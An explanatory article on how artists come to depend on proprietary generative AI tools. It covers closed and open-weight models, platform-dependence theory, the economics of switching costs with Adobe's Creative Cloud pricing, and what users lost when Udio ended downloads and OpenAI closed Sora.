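# Artists' Dependence on Proprietary Generative AI: Lock-in, Control and Style

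## What does it mean for an artist to depend on a proprietary AI system?

Generative AI systems produce pictures, songs, video and text from a description in ordinary language. Each is built around a model that a company or research group has trained on a very large number of existing works. The model stores what it has learned as weights, often billions of numbers, which determine what it produces in response to a request. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, keep it and alter it. With a proprietary (or closed) model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and artists can use the model only through the company's website, app or programming interface.

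An artist who works with a closed model is in effect renting it. The company sets the price, decides which requests to accept and can replace the model or shut it down, and the artist has no copy to fall back on. People disagree about how much this harms artists' creative work.

More than 100 million people have used Suno, a service that turns written descriptions into finished songs, according to company figures in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. More than 2 million pay for a subscription, and by February 2026 annual recurring revenue (subscription income at its current yearly rate) had passed $300 million, or roughly $150 a year for each paying subscriber. The figures don't separate hobbyists from professionals, so they don't show how many people make a living using Suno.

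### One request, from the screen to the server and back

Suppose a songwriter opens Suno and asks for a slow waltz about a ferry that no longer runs, with accordion and a low female voice. The songwriter writes the prompt and can attach their own audio, images or video, but the company chooses which models to offer. In 2026 these were a standard model, a variant that gives less predictable results, and a smaller model for people who do not pay. Paying users typically get a monthly allowance of credits to use on songs, and the company decides how much they can make with each credit.

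Before the model runs, the request usually passes through a filter, which may be a list of forbidden words or a second model trained to spot forbidden content. Suno's filter blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist. Users can reword a blocked request, but they cannot switch the filter off and seldom see the full rule it applies.

Many systems then add hidden instructions, which the company has written and the model receives along with the user's words. Some image services also use a language model to expand a short prompt into a long one that specifies lighting, setting and composition, so the picture is based on a description that the artist only partly wrote.

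Many image models start from random noise and remove it in steps guided by the prompt. Language models and some music models build their output piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations. Both methods use random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different result each time. A number called the seed fixes the random sequence. Someone who has the model's weights and records the seed and settings can recreate the same picture, or very nearly. On a closed service, that depends on whether the company exposes the seed and still runs the same version of the model.

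The system then returns the song, perhaps after another filter has checked it. The songwriter has a good deal of control at this stage and can reject the result and ask again, have a single lyric or chorus changed, or cut up the recording in other software. The file is first stored on the company's servers, and the subscription terms determine who may download it and for what use. A downloaded song will still play whatever happens to the company, but the system needed to make another song in the same voice remains on the company's servers.

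The AI company can also keep a user's prompt, the versions they rejected and the one they chose, as far as its terms and the law allow. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that the company trained its 2026 models on licensed music from Warner and on Suno user data, and carried over what it had learned from earlier models about listeners' preferences. Paying customers therefore also supply training data, though no single customer contributes enough to bargain with.

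### Closed models, open weights and fine-tuning

A website or app is the most restrictive way to use a model. A programming interface, or API, lets an artist's own software send requests directly to the company's servers, usually with more settings and a charge for each request. It suits people who want to build a model into an installation or an editing program, but the model's weights remain on the company's servers.

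Open-weight models change that, because the maker publishes the weights and anyone can download them under the maker's licence. An image model with a few billion weights can run on a home computer with a good graphics card, but the largest language models need machines that few artists own. Makers can publish the weights without publishing the training data, so an artist may have all of a model's weights and still not know whose pictures it was trained on.

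| | Closed model, company's app | Closed model, programming interface | Open-weight model, artist's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Company holds them | Company holds them | Artist has a copy and can alter it, within the licence |
| Hidden instructions | Company writes them | Developer writes most; company may add more | Artist writes them or does without |
| Filters | Company sets them | Company sets them, sometimes with adjustable levels | Artist decides which to run; the licence may still forbid some uses |
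| Price | Subscription or credits | Charge per request | Hardware, electricity and time |
| Stored files | On company servers, under its terms | Artist stores the results; company may keep records | On the artist's own disk |

Many people use open-weight models through a website run by someone else because they lack the hardware or patience to run the models themselves. Their day-to-day position is similar to the one described in the first column, except that another host can offer the same weights.

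Artists can fine-tune models they run themselves and, where the company offers it, closed models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, such as fifty of an illustrator's own drawings, until its output moves towards them. Changing every weight is expensive, so artists often use low-rank adaptation. For example, a table of weights, *W*, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* unchanged and trains two smaller tables, *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000). Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, and the model runs on *W* + *BA*. The illustrator trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million and can save them as a small file, but the file is useful only as a correction to that particular *W*. If *W* is also on the illustrator's disk, they can keep using the two together indefinitely. A company that offers fine-tuning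 of a closed model normally keeps both on its servers, including the part trained on the artist's work.

### Three kinds of control

Artistic independence has often meant freedom from patrons, markets or the state. When studying tools, it helps to distinguish control over the tools, aesthetic choices and finished works. Artists control their tools if they can alter the model and will still be able to use the same one next year. They control aesthetic choices if a picture looks the way it does because they decided it should, rather than because the system produces that look by default. They control finished works if they can keep, sell, change and show them without a company's permission.

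Rights to the output, control over the model and the model's influence on style are separate issues. A songwriter with a paid plan may have full rights to a recording but no say over the model that made it. An illustrator who runs an open-weight model at home controls the tool completely but may still get the same glossy lighting in picture after picture, because that tendency is in the weights regardless of who owns them.

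In *How does generative AI change our notion of what creativity is* (2025), a University of Amsterdam interview with Baptiste Caramiaux of Sorbonne University and the media scholar Thomas Poell, Caramiaux observes that private companies develop most creative AI tools. Caramiaux adds that the features that make these tools attractive, such as speed and ease, shift decisions to the system, "often at the expense of artists' agency". A similar doubt applies here, because the cause Caramiaux names is automation, which a downloaded model performs just as well as a rented one. Caramiaux also expects some artists to keep developing personal ways of working with these systems, and says there is not yet solid research on how the artist's role will change.

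Artists in some lines of work have more independence to lose than others. *Generative AI and creative practices* (2026) contrasts the artworld, where practice is relatively autonomous from economic considerations, with the creative industries, where artistic and market demands apply together. A composer of advertising music who has always worked to a client's brief starts with less independence than a gallery artist. The gallery world also seems to care a good deal about the first kind of control. According to Lev Manovich's essay *A medium that thinks*, the art world usually reserves the label "AI artist" for people who train or fine-tune a model, rather than those who use popular AI tools unmodified.

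### The theory of platform dependence

Media scholars had a theory of reliance on technology companies before generative AI became common. They developed it to explain app stores, social media and streaming, where a company stands between the people who make culture and the people who watch, play or listen to it.

*The platformization of cultural production* (Nieborg and Poell, 2018) examines news and games. A newspaper traditionally ran a two-sided market, selling news to readers and the readers' attention to advertisers. On a large platform, the newspaper becomes one party among many, and the platform company runs the market. Producers then have to cope with changes in ranking, rules and prices that they did not choose and often cannot foresee, while new services keep making them more dependent on the platform. Their products also become what Nieborg and Poell call "contingent" commodities,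 which are modular goods that producers keep reworking and repackaging in response to data about users. For example, a mobile game whose studio adjusts levels and prices every week after release is contingent in this sense, unlike a printed novel.

Idiz and Poell (2024), in *Dependence in the online screen industry*, break dependence down from the producer's side. Reviewing research on streaming services such as Netflix and video platforms such as YouTube, they identify four sources:

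- **Access to data.** Television producers could once get ratings from outside firms such as Nielsen. Streaming services hold the viewing figures themselves and share little of them.
- **Algorithmic curation.** Software decides which works viewers see. Netflix tends to cancel series that miss their targets within 28 days, yet producers have no sense of how prominently it displayed them.
- **Contractual relations.** Streaming services often take the rights to a work outright. Video platforms generally leave rights with the creator but write the terms of service alone.
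- **Monetization.** Streaming services prefer lump sums to payments that grow with success. The live-streaming platform Twitch takes 30% of donations that viewers make in its own virtual currency.

The four affect one another. A producer who does not know how many people watched a series, and cannot affect how many will, has little leverage in negotiating rights or pay. Alex O'Keefe, a writer on the hit series *The Bear*, lived below the poverty line while working on it and was paid nothing more after its release. But in Idiz and Poell's account, producers still have some power. American screenwriters went on strike and won a bonus tied to viewing figures, and Danish producers also made a deal that ties payment to success.

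Nieborg (2025), in *Let's talk about money, data, and platform-dependent cultural production*, argues that one has to ask at which stage dependence arises (creation, distribution, marketing or monetization). A journalist can write a story or record an interview without a platform, but distribution is much harder to manage alone. Nieborg also insists that producers choose how closely to tie themselves to a platform, rather than simply having dependence imposed on them. However, conditions can shift after they choose. Apple's App Store, like other platforms, offered producers better terms when it was new.

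The essay leaves generative AI aside as too recent to analyse, but its account of creation is still relevant. Nieborg recalls hiring an expensive studio to record songs, which students can now do with a phone, although earning money from music is still hard. He found creation to be the freest stage, but a musician who generates songs on a company's server depends on that company at that stage.

### From distribution to tools of making

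Part of this theory had already moved from distribution to tools before AI companies became involved. *Workflow monopolies* (Young, Joseph and Nieborg, 2025) traces the history of Unity, a program for building games and other 3D work. In 2005, users bought a standalone licence for $1,499 or a limited version for $249. The company introduced free licences in 2009, then experimented with subscriptions, data services and a store for ready-made components, where it kept 30% of each sale. The paper calls Unity a "production platform" because making a work, distributing it and earning from it all run through one company's connected services. It contrasts Unity with open-source programs such as Blender and GIMP, which don't tie users to a particular outlet. The evidence, drawn from company documents, news coverage and industry data up to 2023, shows what Unity's owner set out to do but not how developers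 worked around it.

*United We Stand* (Foxman, 2019) draws on 90 interviews with virtual-reality enthusiasts. It found that the Unity game engine set the "rules" of their daily work and pushed them towards popular gaming genres, despite their hopes for the new medium. It is hard to tell from interviews alone how much of this push came from the software and how much from a market that also rewards familiar genres.

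In *TikTok's tools*, Mahetaji and Nieborg (2025) found a similar drift towards integration in the cameras, editors and effects that TikTok gives video makers. Between 2018 and 2024 the company's own tools grew more comprehensive and centralized, while outside tools stayed marginal or had limited connections to the app. A companion study of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, *Where My AI Apps At?* (Nieborg and Mahetaji, 2025), concludes that the company's creation tools, including AI-powered ones, encourage dependence. Young and colleagues expect workflow monopolies like Unity's to form around AI tools too. However, a standalone generator differs importantly from Unity and TikTok because it can export an ordinary sound or image file, which the artist can publish anywhere.

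Idiz and Poell's four sources therefore carry over to different degrees. Contracts carry over almost unchanged, since an individual subscriber must accept the terms of service or go without. Unequal access to data also carries over, although the data differ. The company sees what millions of users asked for, rejected and kept, while an artist sees only their own account. Algorithmic curation fits less well. A generator has no control over a song's visibility once the song has left the service, but its weights and filters limit which songs it can produce.

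YouTube pays creators a share of advertising income, whereas a generator charges them. An artist who leaves YouTube risks losing an audience and an income, while one who cancels a generator loses a tool and the time and work needed to move to another. Dependence on a generator is probably milder, but it also gives the artist less leverage. Striking screenwriters could withhold scripts that the studios needed, but a subscriber can withhold only a fee. Those who have obtained a share of Suno's revenue, including Warner, are rightsholders with something the company wanted to license.

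The idea of the contingent commodity applies most clearly to the model, which the company reworks with user data while artists are relying on it. A finished recording on an artist's disk does not change, but some musicians choose to make their songs contingent. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, for example, lets fans remix his original music on Suno by changing the lyrics and production style.

The concept may not fit every artist's use of a generator. A platform in Nieborg's sense connects groups of people, such as players and game studios, but a generator can serve an artist who deals with nobody else. In *The Platformization of Everything*, Helmond (2026) argues that "platformization" has lost precision because scholars so often confuse it with digitization, and proposes keeping the term for the process that makes a practice "platform-ready". By that definition, putting a song into a form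 that fans can remix inside Suno is platformization, but generating a sketch to print and paint over is not. The preprint *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* takes a broader view, in which AI grows out of the platform economy and brings its own economic, epistemic and political shifts.

Research on game-making tools gives some support to those who find the theory too gloomy. *Platformisation in game development* (Chia et al., 2020) compared Unity with Twine, a tool for interactive stories, and examined the independent and fringe communities that use and govern such software. It finds platformization more ambiguous than a fixed process that companies direct from the top. Gatie's routine is an example of this ambiguity. He turns rough ideas into demos with Suno and then finishes the songs with his producers, so he uses the company's model for one stage of the work, which musicians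 can also complete in other ways.

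## What makes an AI tool hard to leave?

Gatie and other musicians can make a demo without Suno, but switching to another way of working still takes effort. Someone who has used the same generator for two years has learned how it responds to particular words, has arranged files around it and may have colleagues who rely on the same service. Economists call the burden of giving such things up and starting again a switching cost. They studied it in banking, air travel and computing long before people subscribed to image models.

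*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys research on switching costs. By its definition, customers face a switching cost when they would have to repeat an investment in their current seller to use another one. The investment may be equipment, time spent learning a product or the work of setting up a relationship. It can also be psychological, since people tend to adjust their preferences to favour products they have already chosen.

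### When leaving pays

Suppose that moving to another tool costs an artist *S*, counted once. Let *d* be the amount by which the present tool is worse or dearer each month than the best alternative, and *T* the number of months the artist expects to go on doing this kind of work. Staying is the cheaper choice as long as

*d* × *T* < *S*

Suppose an illustrator would need 60 hours to become as quick with a rival image generator as with the current one, and values an hour at $40. The switching cost, *S*, is then $2,400, or $100 a month over 24 months. Switching is worthwhile only if the rival's combined advantage in quality and price, *d*, is more than $100 a month. If both subscriptions cost the same and the rival would save two hours of work a month, *d* is $80 and the illustrator stays. If it would save three hours, *d* is $120 and the illustrator leaves.

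The monthly disadvantage an illustrator would put up with before switching depends heavily on *T*, the number of months of work they have left. It is $400 for someone with six months left and $50 for someone with 48. Lock-in is a problem for established users, since a beginner has to learn some tool in any case and the cost of learning gives them no reason to prefer one company's.

Forced updates can briefly loosen lock-in, although the illustrator is worse off whether they stay or leave. Suppose the company replaces its model and the illustrator must spend 25 hours relearning the service, a cost *U* of $1,000. They bear that cost only if they stay, so the extra cost of leaving falls to *S* − *U*, or $1,400, and the monthly threshold drops to about $58. If the update wiped out all 60 hours of learning, even a slightly better rival would be worth moving to. Once the illustrator has spent the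 25 hours, they can't recover them by leaving, so the extra cost of leaving returns to the full $2,400.

Farrell and Klemperer separate learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned a second program can go back to the first without learning it again, but someone who rents equipment has to return it and arrange a new rental each time they switch. The distinction is less clear with generative AI, because a skill learned on one version of a model may be partly out of date when the artist returns a year later.

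### Cheap at first, dearer later

A locked-in customer does not necessarily pay more in total. In the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods and cannot promise future prices. If each period is a year, serving the customer costs either company $240 a year, and switching costs the customer $120, then the customer's current company can charge just under $360 in the second year. The rival cannot profitably charge less than $240, and the customer would lose another $120 by switching. Both companies expect this extra $120 and compete for it in the first year, which pushes that year's price down to $120. The customer pays $480 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

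When a company charges little at first and more once customers are locked in, customers who can choose how much to buy will buy too much at the low price and too little at the high one. For example, when printers are sold below cost and ink is expensive, people buy a more advanced printer than they need and then print too little (Klemperer, 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). Klemperer reports that switching costs raise companies' profits in most theoretical models, but that there was little convincing evidence from real markets. A company that must charge old and new customers the same price tends to raise it as its customer base grows, because it has more to gain from existing customers than from winning new ones. That leaves room for a new company to compete for beginners.

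Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, uses a version of this pricing for Creative Cloud, a subscription to more than 20 programs. In August 2026, Adobe's *Terms and Conditions* offered first-time subscribers the Pro version for $34.99 a month for a year. It then renewed at whatever price was current, which in August was $69.99 a month. In November the first-year price fell to $29.99 a month. Petzold (2026), in *Adobe Black Friday 2026 Cuts Creative Cloud Pro to $29.99 a Month*, called this a good deal with "a trap built into month thirteen".

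The increase from $29.99 to $69.99 a month adds up to $480 over a year. In the two-period model, the gap between the early and late prices is twice the switching cost, so leaving Adobe would cost $240. This is probably a poor estimate, because companies also use discounts to reach people who would never pay full price, and Adobe's rivals do not sell identical programs.

The switching-cost model also helps to separate the effects of closed ownership from those of generative AI itself. An artist who has spent 60 hours learning an open-weight model would face the same relearning in switching as a user of a closed model. But no seller can use this to charge them more, because they already have the weights.

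### What an artist can take along

The 60 hours in the example are a simplification, because an artist builds up several things in a tool, and some are much easier to move to another tool than others.

| What the artist has built up | What usually moves | What usually needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt skill | Vocabulary for light, lenses, instruments or mood; the habit of testing variations | Knowledge of how one model reacts to particular words and settings |
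| Saved style references | The original pictures or recordings, if the artist kept copies | Presets and codes that work in one service only |
| Custom models | The examples used for training | The trained weights, where the company keeps them |
| Project libraries | Finished files in common formats | Prompt histories, boards, and fonts that came with the subscription |
| Links to editing software | Exporting from one program and importing into another | Functions inside the editor; scripts for one company's programming interface |
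| Client and team routines | Briefs and the general order of work | Shared templates, colleagues' training, lists of approved tools |

Custom models are the clearest example of something artists can't take with them when they leave an AI tool. An illustrator who fine-tuned a closed model on fifty drawings still has the drawings, and can train another company's model on them if that company offers fine-tuning. But the second model's images won't look quite the same, even with the same training examples. Companies can also replace a custom model without the customer doing anything, as Suno has. With an open-weight model, the artist can at least keep running the old fine-tuned version while trying out a new one.

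Libraries take longer to make a tool hard to leave. Adobe's *Creative Cloud Pro brings new tools and creative controls* (2025) lists more than 30,000 fonts, unlimited shared libraries, 100 gigabytes of storage and millions of stock pictures and templates among a subscriber's benefits. These are easy to replace for the next job, but harder to do without when returning to old work. For example, if a client wants a corrected reprint of a brochure from four years ago, the designer needs the same fonts, linked pictures and layout program to open it properly.

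An artist cannot change routines shared with other people alone. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs, which arise when a buyer wants their own purchases to work together, from network effects, which arise when a buyer wants to be compatible with other users. A freelance retoucher who sends layered Photoshop files to an agency faces both. The retoucher can learn a new program over a few weekends, but the agency will still ask for Photoshop files.

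Clients can also stop an artist from upgrading. In November 2026, *The New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027. According to Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026), the newspaper warned that new AI features operate "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can lead to metadata that labels a photograph as AI-generated. The *Times* wanted photographers to use an earlier version on its assignments (Secchi, *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027*, 2026). So a photographer who works for both the *Times* and an advertising client who wants the newest features may need two versions of Photoshop, and can have them only while Adobe keeps the older one available.

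### Bundles, prices and the fee for leaving

When one subscription covers many programs, artists have a reason to choose the AI tool that comes with it. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "shopping costs" for the trouble of buying different products from several suppliers at once. This trouble favours companies with a full range of products and makes it hard for a newcomer with only one to compete. A generator inside Photoshop saves the artist an export, an upload and a second bill, so a separate generator has to be better by enough to make up for all three.

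Adobe rearranged its plans around AI in 2025. The All Apps plan had cost individuals in North America $59.99 a month on an annual contract, according to Digital Camera World's *Adobe is raising prices again*. From 17 June, Adobe renamed it Creative Cloud Pro and raised the monthly price to $69.99 at each customer's next renewal. The price without an annual contract rose from $89.99 to $104.99, according to TechRadar's *The price of AI?*, while business plans rose from $89.99 to $99.99 per person. Adobe also introduced a cheaper plan, Creative Cloud Standard, at $54.99.

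The Pro and Standard plans contain the same desktop programs and differ mostly in AI. According to Adobe's *Changes to Creative Cloud for individuals plans including students and teachers plans*, last updated in February 2026, Pro customers get unlimited use of ordinary image features, such as Generative Fill, which paints new content into part of a picture. They also get 4,000 credits a month for video and audio, enough for up to 40 five-second clips. Standard customers get 25 credits a month for the image features and none for video or audio. New subscribers to a single program, such as Photoshop, also get 25. Digital Camera World reports that the photography plans' earlier allowance was 100 credits.

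Adobe says the new price reflects the AI features as well as faster and better programs. The Standard plan is a point in the company's favour, because a designer who has no use for AI can keep the desktop programs and pay $5 a month less than before. But Adobe moved existing customers to the more expensive plan unless they chose otherwise, with an email 30 days before renewal. Standard costs $15 a month less than Pro, so a designer on Standard can spend up to that much on an outside generator without exceeding the price of Pro, but then has to move pictures between programs.

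In the Adobe forum thread *MASSIVE Price Increase?* (2025), one user wrote that their team was looking into moving all but one member to Affinity, a competing design program. Keeping one subscription would presumably let the team continue to open Adobe files for clients, which would make leaving much easier for everyone else. This is only one team's plan, but it suggests that a studio can leave gradually.

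Pro customers can also use other companies' models in Firefly, Adobe's app for generating pictures, video and sound. The first were models from Google and OpenAI and the image model Flux. An artist who dislikes Adobe's own model can easily switch to another from a menu and keep the same boards, libraries and bill. This doesn't make it any easier to leave Adobe, and Standard customers can't use the other models. Whether artists are locked in therefore depends on whether the question is about the model or the subscription.

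In November, Adobe extended an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on request, across Creative Cloud (Adobe, 2026). It also previewed a way for artists to operate Creative Cloud programs from other companies' agents. An artist could then change agents without changing editing software, but would still need an Adobe subscription.

Some switching costs come only from a contract. SCL's *CMA investigates Adobe over concerns about cancellation fees* (2026) reported that under Adobe's British terms, a customer on the annual plan with monthly payments who cancels after the first 14 days owes half of the remaining year's cost. On a hypothetical plan of £60 a month, cancelling after four months would cost half of £480, or £240. The fee shrinks every month until renewal, while skills and libraries mostly grow, so the fee is highest when customers have the least else to lose by leaving.

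Regulators have objected to how Adobe handles this fee. The US government alleged that the company hid it in fine print and obstructed people who tried to cancel, according to the Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations*. The proposed order of March 2026 doesn't ban the fee, but it requires Adobe to state it clearly, make cancellation easy, pay $75 million in penalties and offer customers $75 million in free services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 19 March, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Adobe* (2026).

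Adobe denied wrongdoing, as ARY News' *Adobe pays $75 million to settle US lawsuit over termination fees* reported, and said it had made signing up and cancelling simpler in recent years. In its statement on the settlement, Adobe (2026) defended subscriptions as a cheaper way to give people continuous updates and online features. A monthly plan does spare a beginner a large first payment, but an artist who stops paying loses the programs, which was not true of software bought outright.

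### What news publishers expected

News publishers had to think about AI suppliers before most artists did. A total of 121 news workers at 33 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany described, in interviews between June 2021 and December 2022, how they relied on AI from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They used it to transcribe recordings, read articles aloud, translate, search large sets of documents and moderate comments. Most said that building such systems themselves would cost too much or was not a publisher's job.

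They disagreed about whether they could leave. About a quarter saw the technology companies as ordinary suppliers and were not worried. An executive at a large publisher said that if Amazon's synthetic voice stopped suiting them, they would use Google's, and after that Microsoft's. Others thought this was unrealistic. A data manager in Britain compared switching providers to moving an entire factory while it was running, and an American engineer pointed out that there were only three providers.

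Both sides may have been right about different tools. A publisher can replace a synthetic voice without changing much else, because the voice takes in text and returns sound. A cloud system that holds the archive, the reader data and the publisher's own software is harder to replace. The same difference probably exists among artists' tools. A novelist who asks a chatbot for ten possible titles can use a different chatbot tomorrow, but an animation studio that has connected a generator to its asset library and review software would have the same difficulty switching as the data manager.

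The interviewees also worried that publishers would lose the expertise to do the work themselves, which would make leaving harder each year. These were predictions, and the sample was not designed to represent the interviewees' organisations. The interviews also ended just as ChatGPT appeared. Illustrators usually have less to move than publishers, but most don't have engineers or purchasing departments to help them move it.

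### Reasons to think lock-in is weak

One advantage of generative AI over older software is that people give it instructions in ordinary language. Someone who moves from one 3D program to another has to learn new menus and shortcuts, while a prompt for a rainy street lit from the left will produce some kind of rainy street in any image generator. If most prompting skill carries over like this, the 60 hours in the example are far too many.

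There is some evidence that skill matters. When Adobe (2026) asked creative professionals in a March 2026 survey why their AI results were improving, 40% said they were getting better at prompting, 27% said the tools were getting better, and 33% credited both equally. About four in five needed at least three prompts to get what they wanted. Adobe also reports in *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026) that longer prompts generally work better and that the average prompt grew over the previous year. People are evidently learning something, but the survey didn't ask whether it would help them with other tools. Learning to describe a scene in more detail would carry over to another service, but learning which words one model ignores would not. Researchers could test how much carries over by giving practised users of one generator and beginners the same task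 on another generator and comparing their times.

Leaving a tool is easier for artists who have already learned another one. Adobe (2025) found that 60% of creators had used more than one generative AI tool in the previous three months. If 40 of the illustrator's 60 hours are for learning the new tool and 20 are for moving files and retraining a custom model, regularly using a rival tool cuts the cost of leaving from $2,400 to $800, and the monthly threshold from $100 to about $33. The illustrator has to pay for both services in the meantime.

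Figures above 60% need careful interpretation. The March 2026 survey found that 91% of creative professionals use more than one model for each piece of work, but a person can do that without leaving Firefly, because Adobe sells access to several models. EMARKETER, citing a survey by the audio company Wondercraft, reports that most creators use three or more AI tools, with ChatGPT, VEED, Canva and ElevenLabs at the top of the list. Those tools mostly do different jobs. A creator who writes scripts with ChatGPT, makes voices with ElevenLabs and edits in VEED may have no replacement for any of them. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) describes a studio of about fifty people that uses every major AI platform covered in the book in live production. That studio comes closer to having real alternatives, but it can divide the work of learning the tools among its staff, which one person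 can't do.

Rapid improvement by rivals puts pressure on companies to treat their customers well, but it also shortens the period over which an artist can recover the cost of moving. Suppose a rival's new model would be worth $300 a month to the illustrator, who expects the current provider to catch up in four months. The illustrator would gain $1,200 by moving but spend $2,400 to do it, so it makes sense to wait. Waiting does little harm unless the provider falls behind for good or raises its price, and by then the illustrator may have another year of work stored there.

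The surveys count tools in use at one moment and don't follow the same artists over time to see who leaves, where they go and what they lose by switching. According to 9to5Mac's *Adobe survey* (2026), 75% of more than 16,000 creators call creative AI integrated or essential to how they work. But this shows dependence on the technology, not on a particular supplier, and someone who couldn't work without AI might still change suppliers every month.

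Economists have measured switching costs in other markets by looking at what people bought. Farrell and Klemperer describe an analysis which found that American government agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after the analysis accounted for other reasons to prefer it. In Norway, the estimated cost of moving a bank loan was about 4% of the loan. Households buying breakfast cereal behaved as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals involves no files, contracts or training, so habit alone may keep people with a product they could easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer caution that these studies treat customers as if they ignore future prices.

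A comparable study of generators would need monthly records of which tools each artist paid for, along with the cost and quality of the alternatives at the time. AI companies can see when their subscribers cancel but usually not where they go next, so the payment records would have to come from the artists or their card statements.

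## What happens when the company changes or closes the tool?

Artists can lose a generator they are happy with. In October 2025 the song generator Udio stopped letting people download the songs they had made. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. In September 2026 Suno limited downloads and, six days later, withdrew all its existing models.

Users lost something different in each case. Udio's subscribers could still use the same models but couldn't take songs out of the service. Suno's subscribers could still play all their songs but couldn't make new ones with the model they were used to. Sora's users lost the generator altogether and had to save their videos before OpenAI deleted them.

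### Udio: songs that can't leave

Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Udio, which opened to the public in April 2024. Like Suno, it generates complete songs. That summer Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies for copyright infringement. Universal's complaint included Udio songs that resembled the label's recordings. The Independent's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* describes one example, in which a prompt containing the words "tempting", "girl", "smokey" and "hitsville" allegedly produced a song with the same chords as The Temptations' "My Girl" and a very similar melody.

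Universal and Udio settled on 29 October 2025. Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) announced a new subscription service for 2026, with models trained on licensed music. Until then, Udio's existing service would continue as a "walled garden", in which people can make and play songs but not take them elsewhere. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, told users that downloads would end on the day of the settlement. He said he hated removing the feature but that the partnership required it.

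Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that Udio subscribers could no longer put their tracks on streaming services or use them in their own content. A podcaster who had made a theme tune and left it on Udio's servers could still listen to it there, but not use it in the next episode.

After a weekend of angry posts on Reddit, Udio gave people 48 hours to download their songs, starting at 11 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 3 November, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. VCPost's *Udio Users Scramble to Save Creations as Universal Settlement Forces Policy Shift* (2025) reports that songs downloaded in that period kept the old terms, including the right to use them commercially, although people on the free plan had to credit Udio. Users who had not heard about this by Wednesday morning could then play their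 songs only on Udio.

Udio compensated subscribers on its two paid plans, Standard and Pro, with 1,200 credits, and gave every subscriber another 1,000 that never expire. Two 130-second songs used four credits, so the 1,000 credits were enough for 500 songs. The compensation was generous to someone who makes songs for fun and listens to them in the app, but worth very little to someone who needed a file for a client.

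Udio had a reasonable case for settling. It was a small company facing lawsuits from all three major labels, and losing might have closed the service. Some musicians also welcomed the deal. The Artist Rights Alliance, a group led by musicians, called it a step towards a "legitimate AI marketplace", but said licensing had to be open to all music creators, not only large rights holders. Musicians had interests on both sides, since some had made songs with Udio and others believed AI companies had used their recordings without paying.

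Udio's downloads were still off in August 2026, according to RGB.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*, a reference page based on Udio's help centre. By then Standard subscribers could use up to 2,400 credits a month, twice as many as before the settlement, but the models dated from March 2025. In July, Udio had added copy protection to its streams (Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026)), which makes it harder to record a song as it plays.

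Between November 2025 and April 2026, Udio signed licensing agreements with Warner, Kobalt, Believe and Merlin, which represents independent labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Sony did not sign one, and it sued Udio again in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*.

Starstruck, the planned successor, is for a different kind of customer. The music-technology analyst Cherie Hu, in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, described a private demonstration that Sanchez gave in April 2026. Fans will pick an artist and a song, then ask for a cover, a remix or a new composition. Artists will choose whether to take part and will earn money each time. The recording will belong to the artist's rights holder, and nobody will be able to export it. A songwriter who used Udio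 to make demos will have little use for it.

Sanchez defends the closed design by saying that most artists and rights holders would not be comfortable with the technology otherwise. But the partnership did not give Udio exclusive access to Universal's artists. Universal announced an AI remixing deal with Spotify in May 2026 and another platform with the AI audio company ElevenLabs in September (Dellinger, 2026, *The Record Labels Are Done Fighting AI. Now They Want a Cut*).

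There is little good evidence about where Udio's users went. The Associated Press wrote of an "apparent exodus" of paying users, but it quoted posts from people who were angry that week. heise online's *AI Music* likewise found many people in a Discord chat who had lost interest in using Udio. These complaints are anecdotal, and people who say they will cancel don't always do so.

Hu reports that in spring 2026, Udio's most popular songs got about 100 plays a month, while Suno's top songs regularly passed 200,000. Hu blames Udio's walled garden, because people want to share what they make. This is plausible, but Udio was also offering old models and putting its effort into Starstruck. Without figures from before October 2025, it is hard to tell how much the loss of downloads contributed. The comparison also counts only listening within each service, so it leaves out people who make songs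 for private use.

### Sora: a month to finish

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. In September 2025 it released an app that let people put themselves into short AI-generated videos, and the app soon topped Apple's download chart. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI told users in a farewell message, "What you made with Sora mattered" (OPB, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). The message gave no closing date, and OpenAI had been releasing updates up to that week, according to VentureBeat.

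The app and website closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI gave more time to developers who had built Sora into their own products, saying the programming interface would close on 24 September. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explains how people could request a copy of their videos after the app closed. Finally, OpenAI will permanently delete all data from a person's use of Sora. It gave no date for this, but said it would email users first if it could offer a final export period.

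The closure doesn't affect exported clips, but it makes unfinished work harder to complete. Suppose a director is making a short film from 40 Sora clips and notices in May that the main character is wearing the wrong coat in one of them. The director can no longer generate the shot again in Sora, so they must cut it, repair it by hand, or use another company's generator and hope that the face and light match the other 39 clips.

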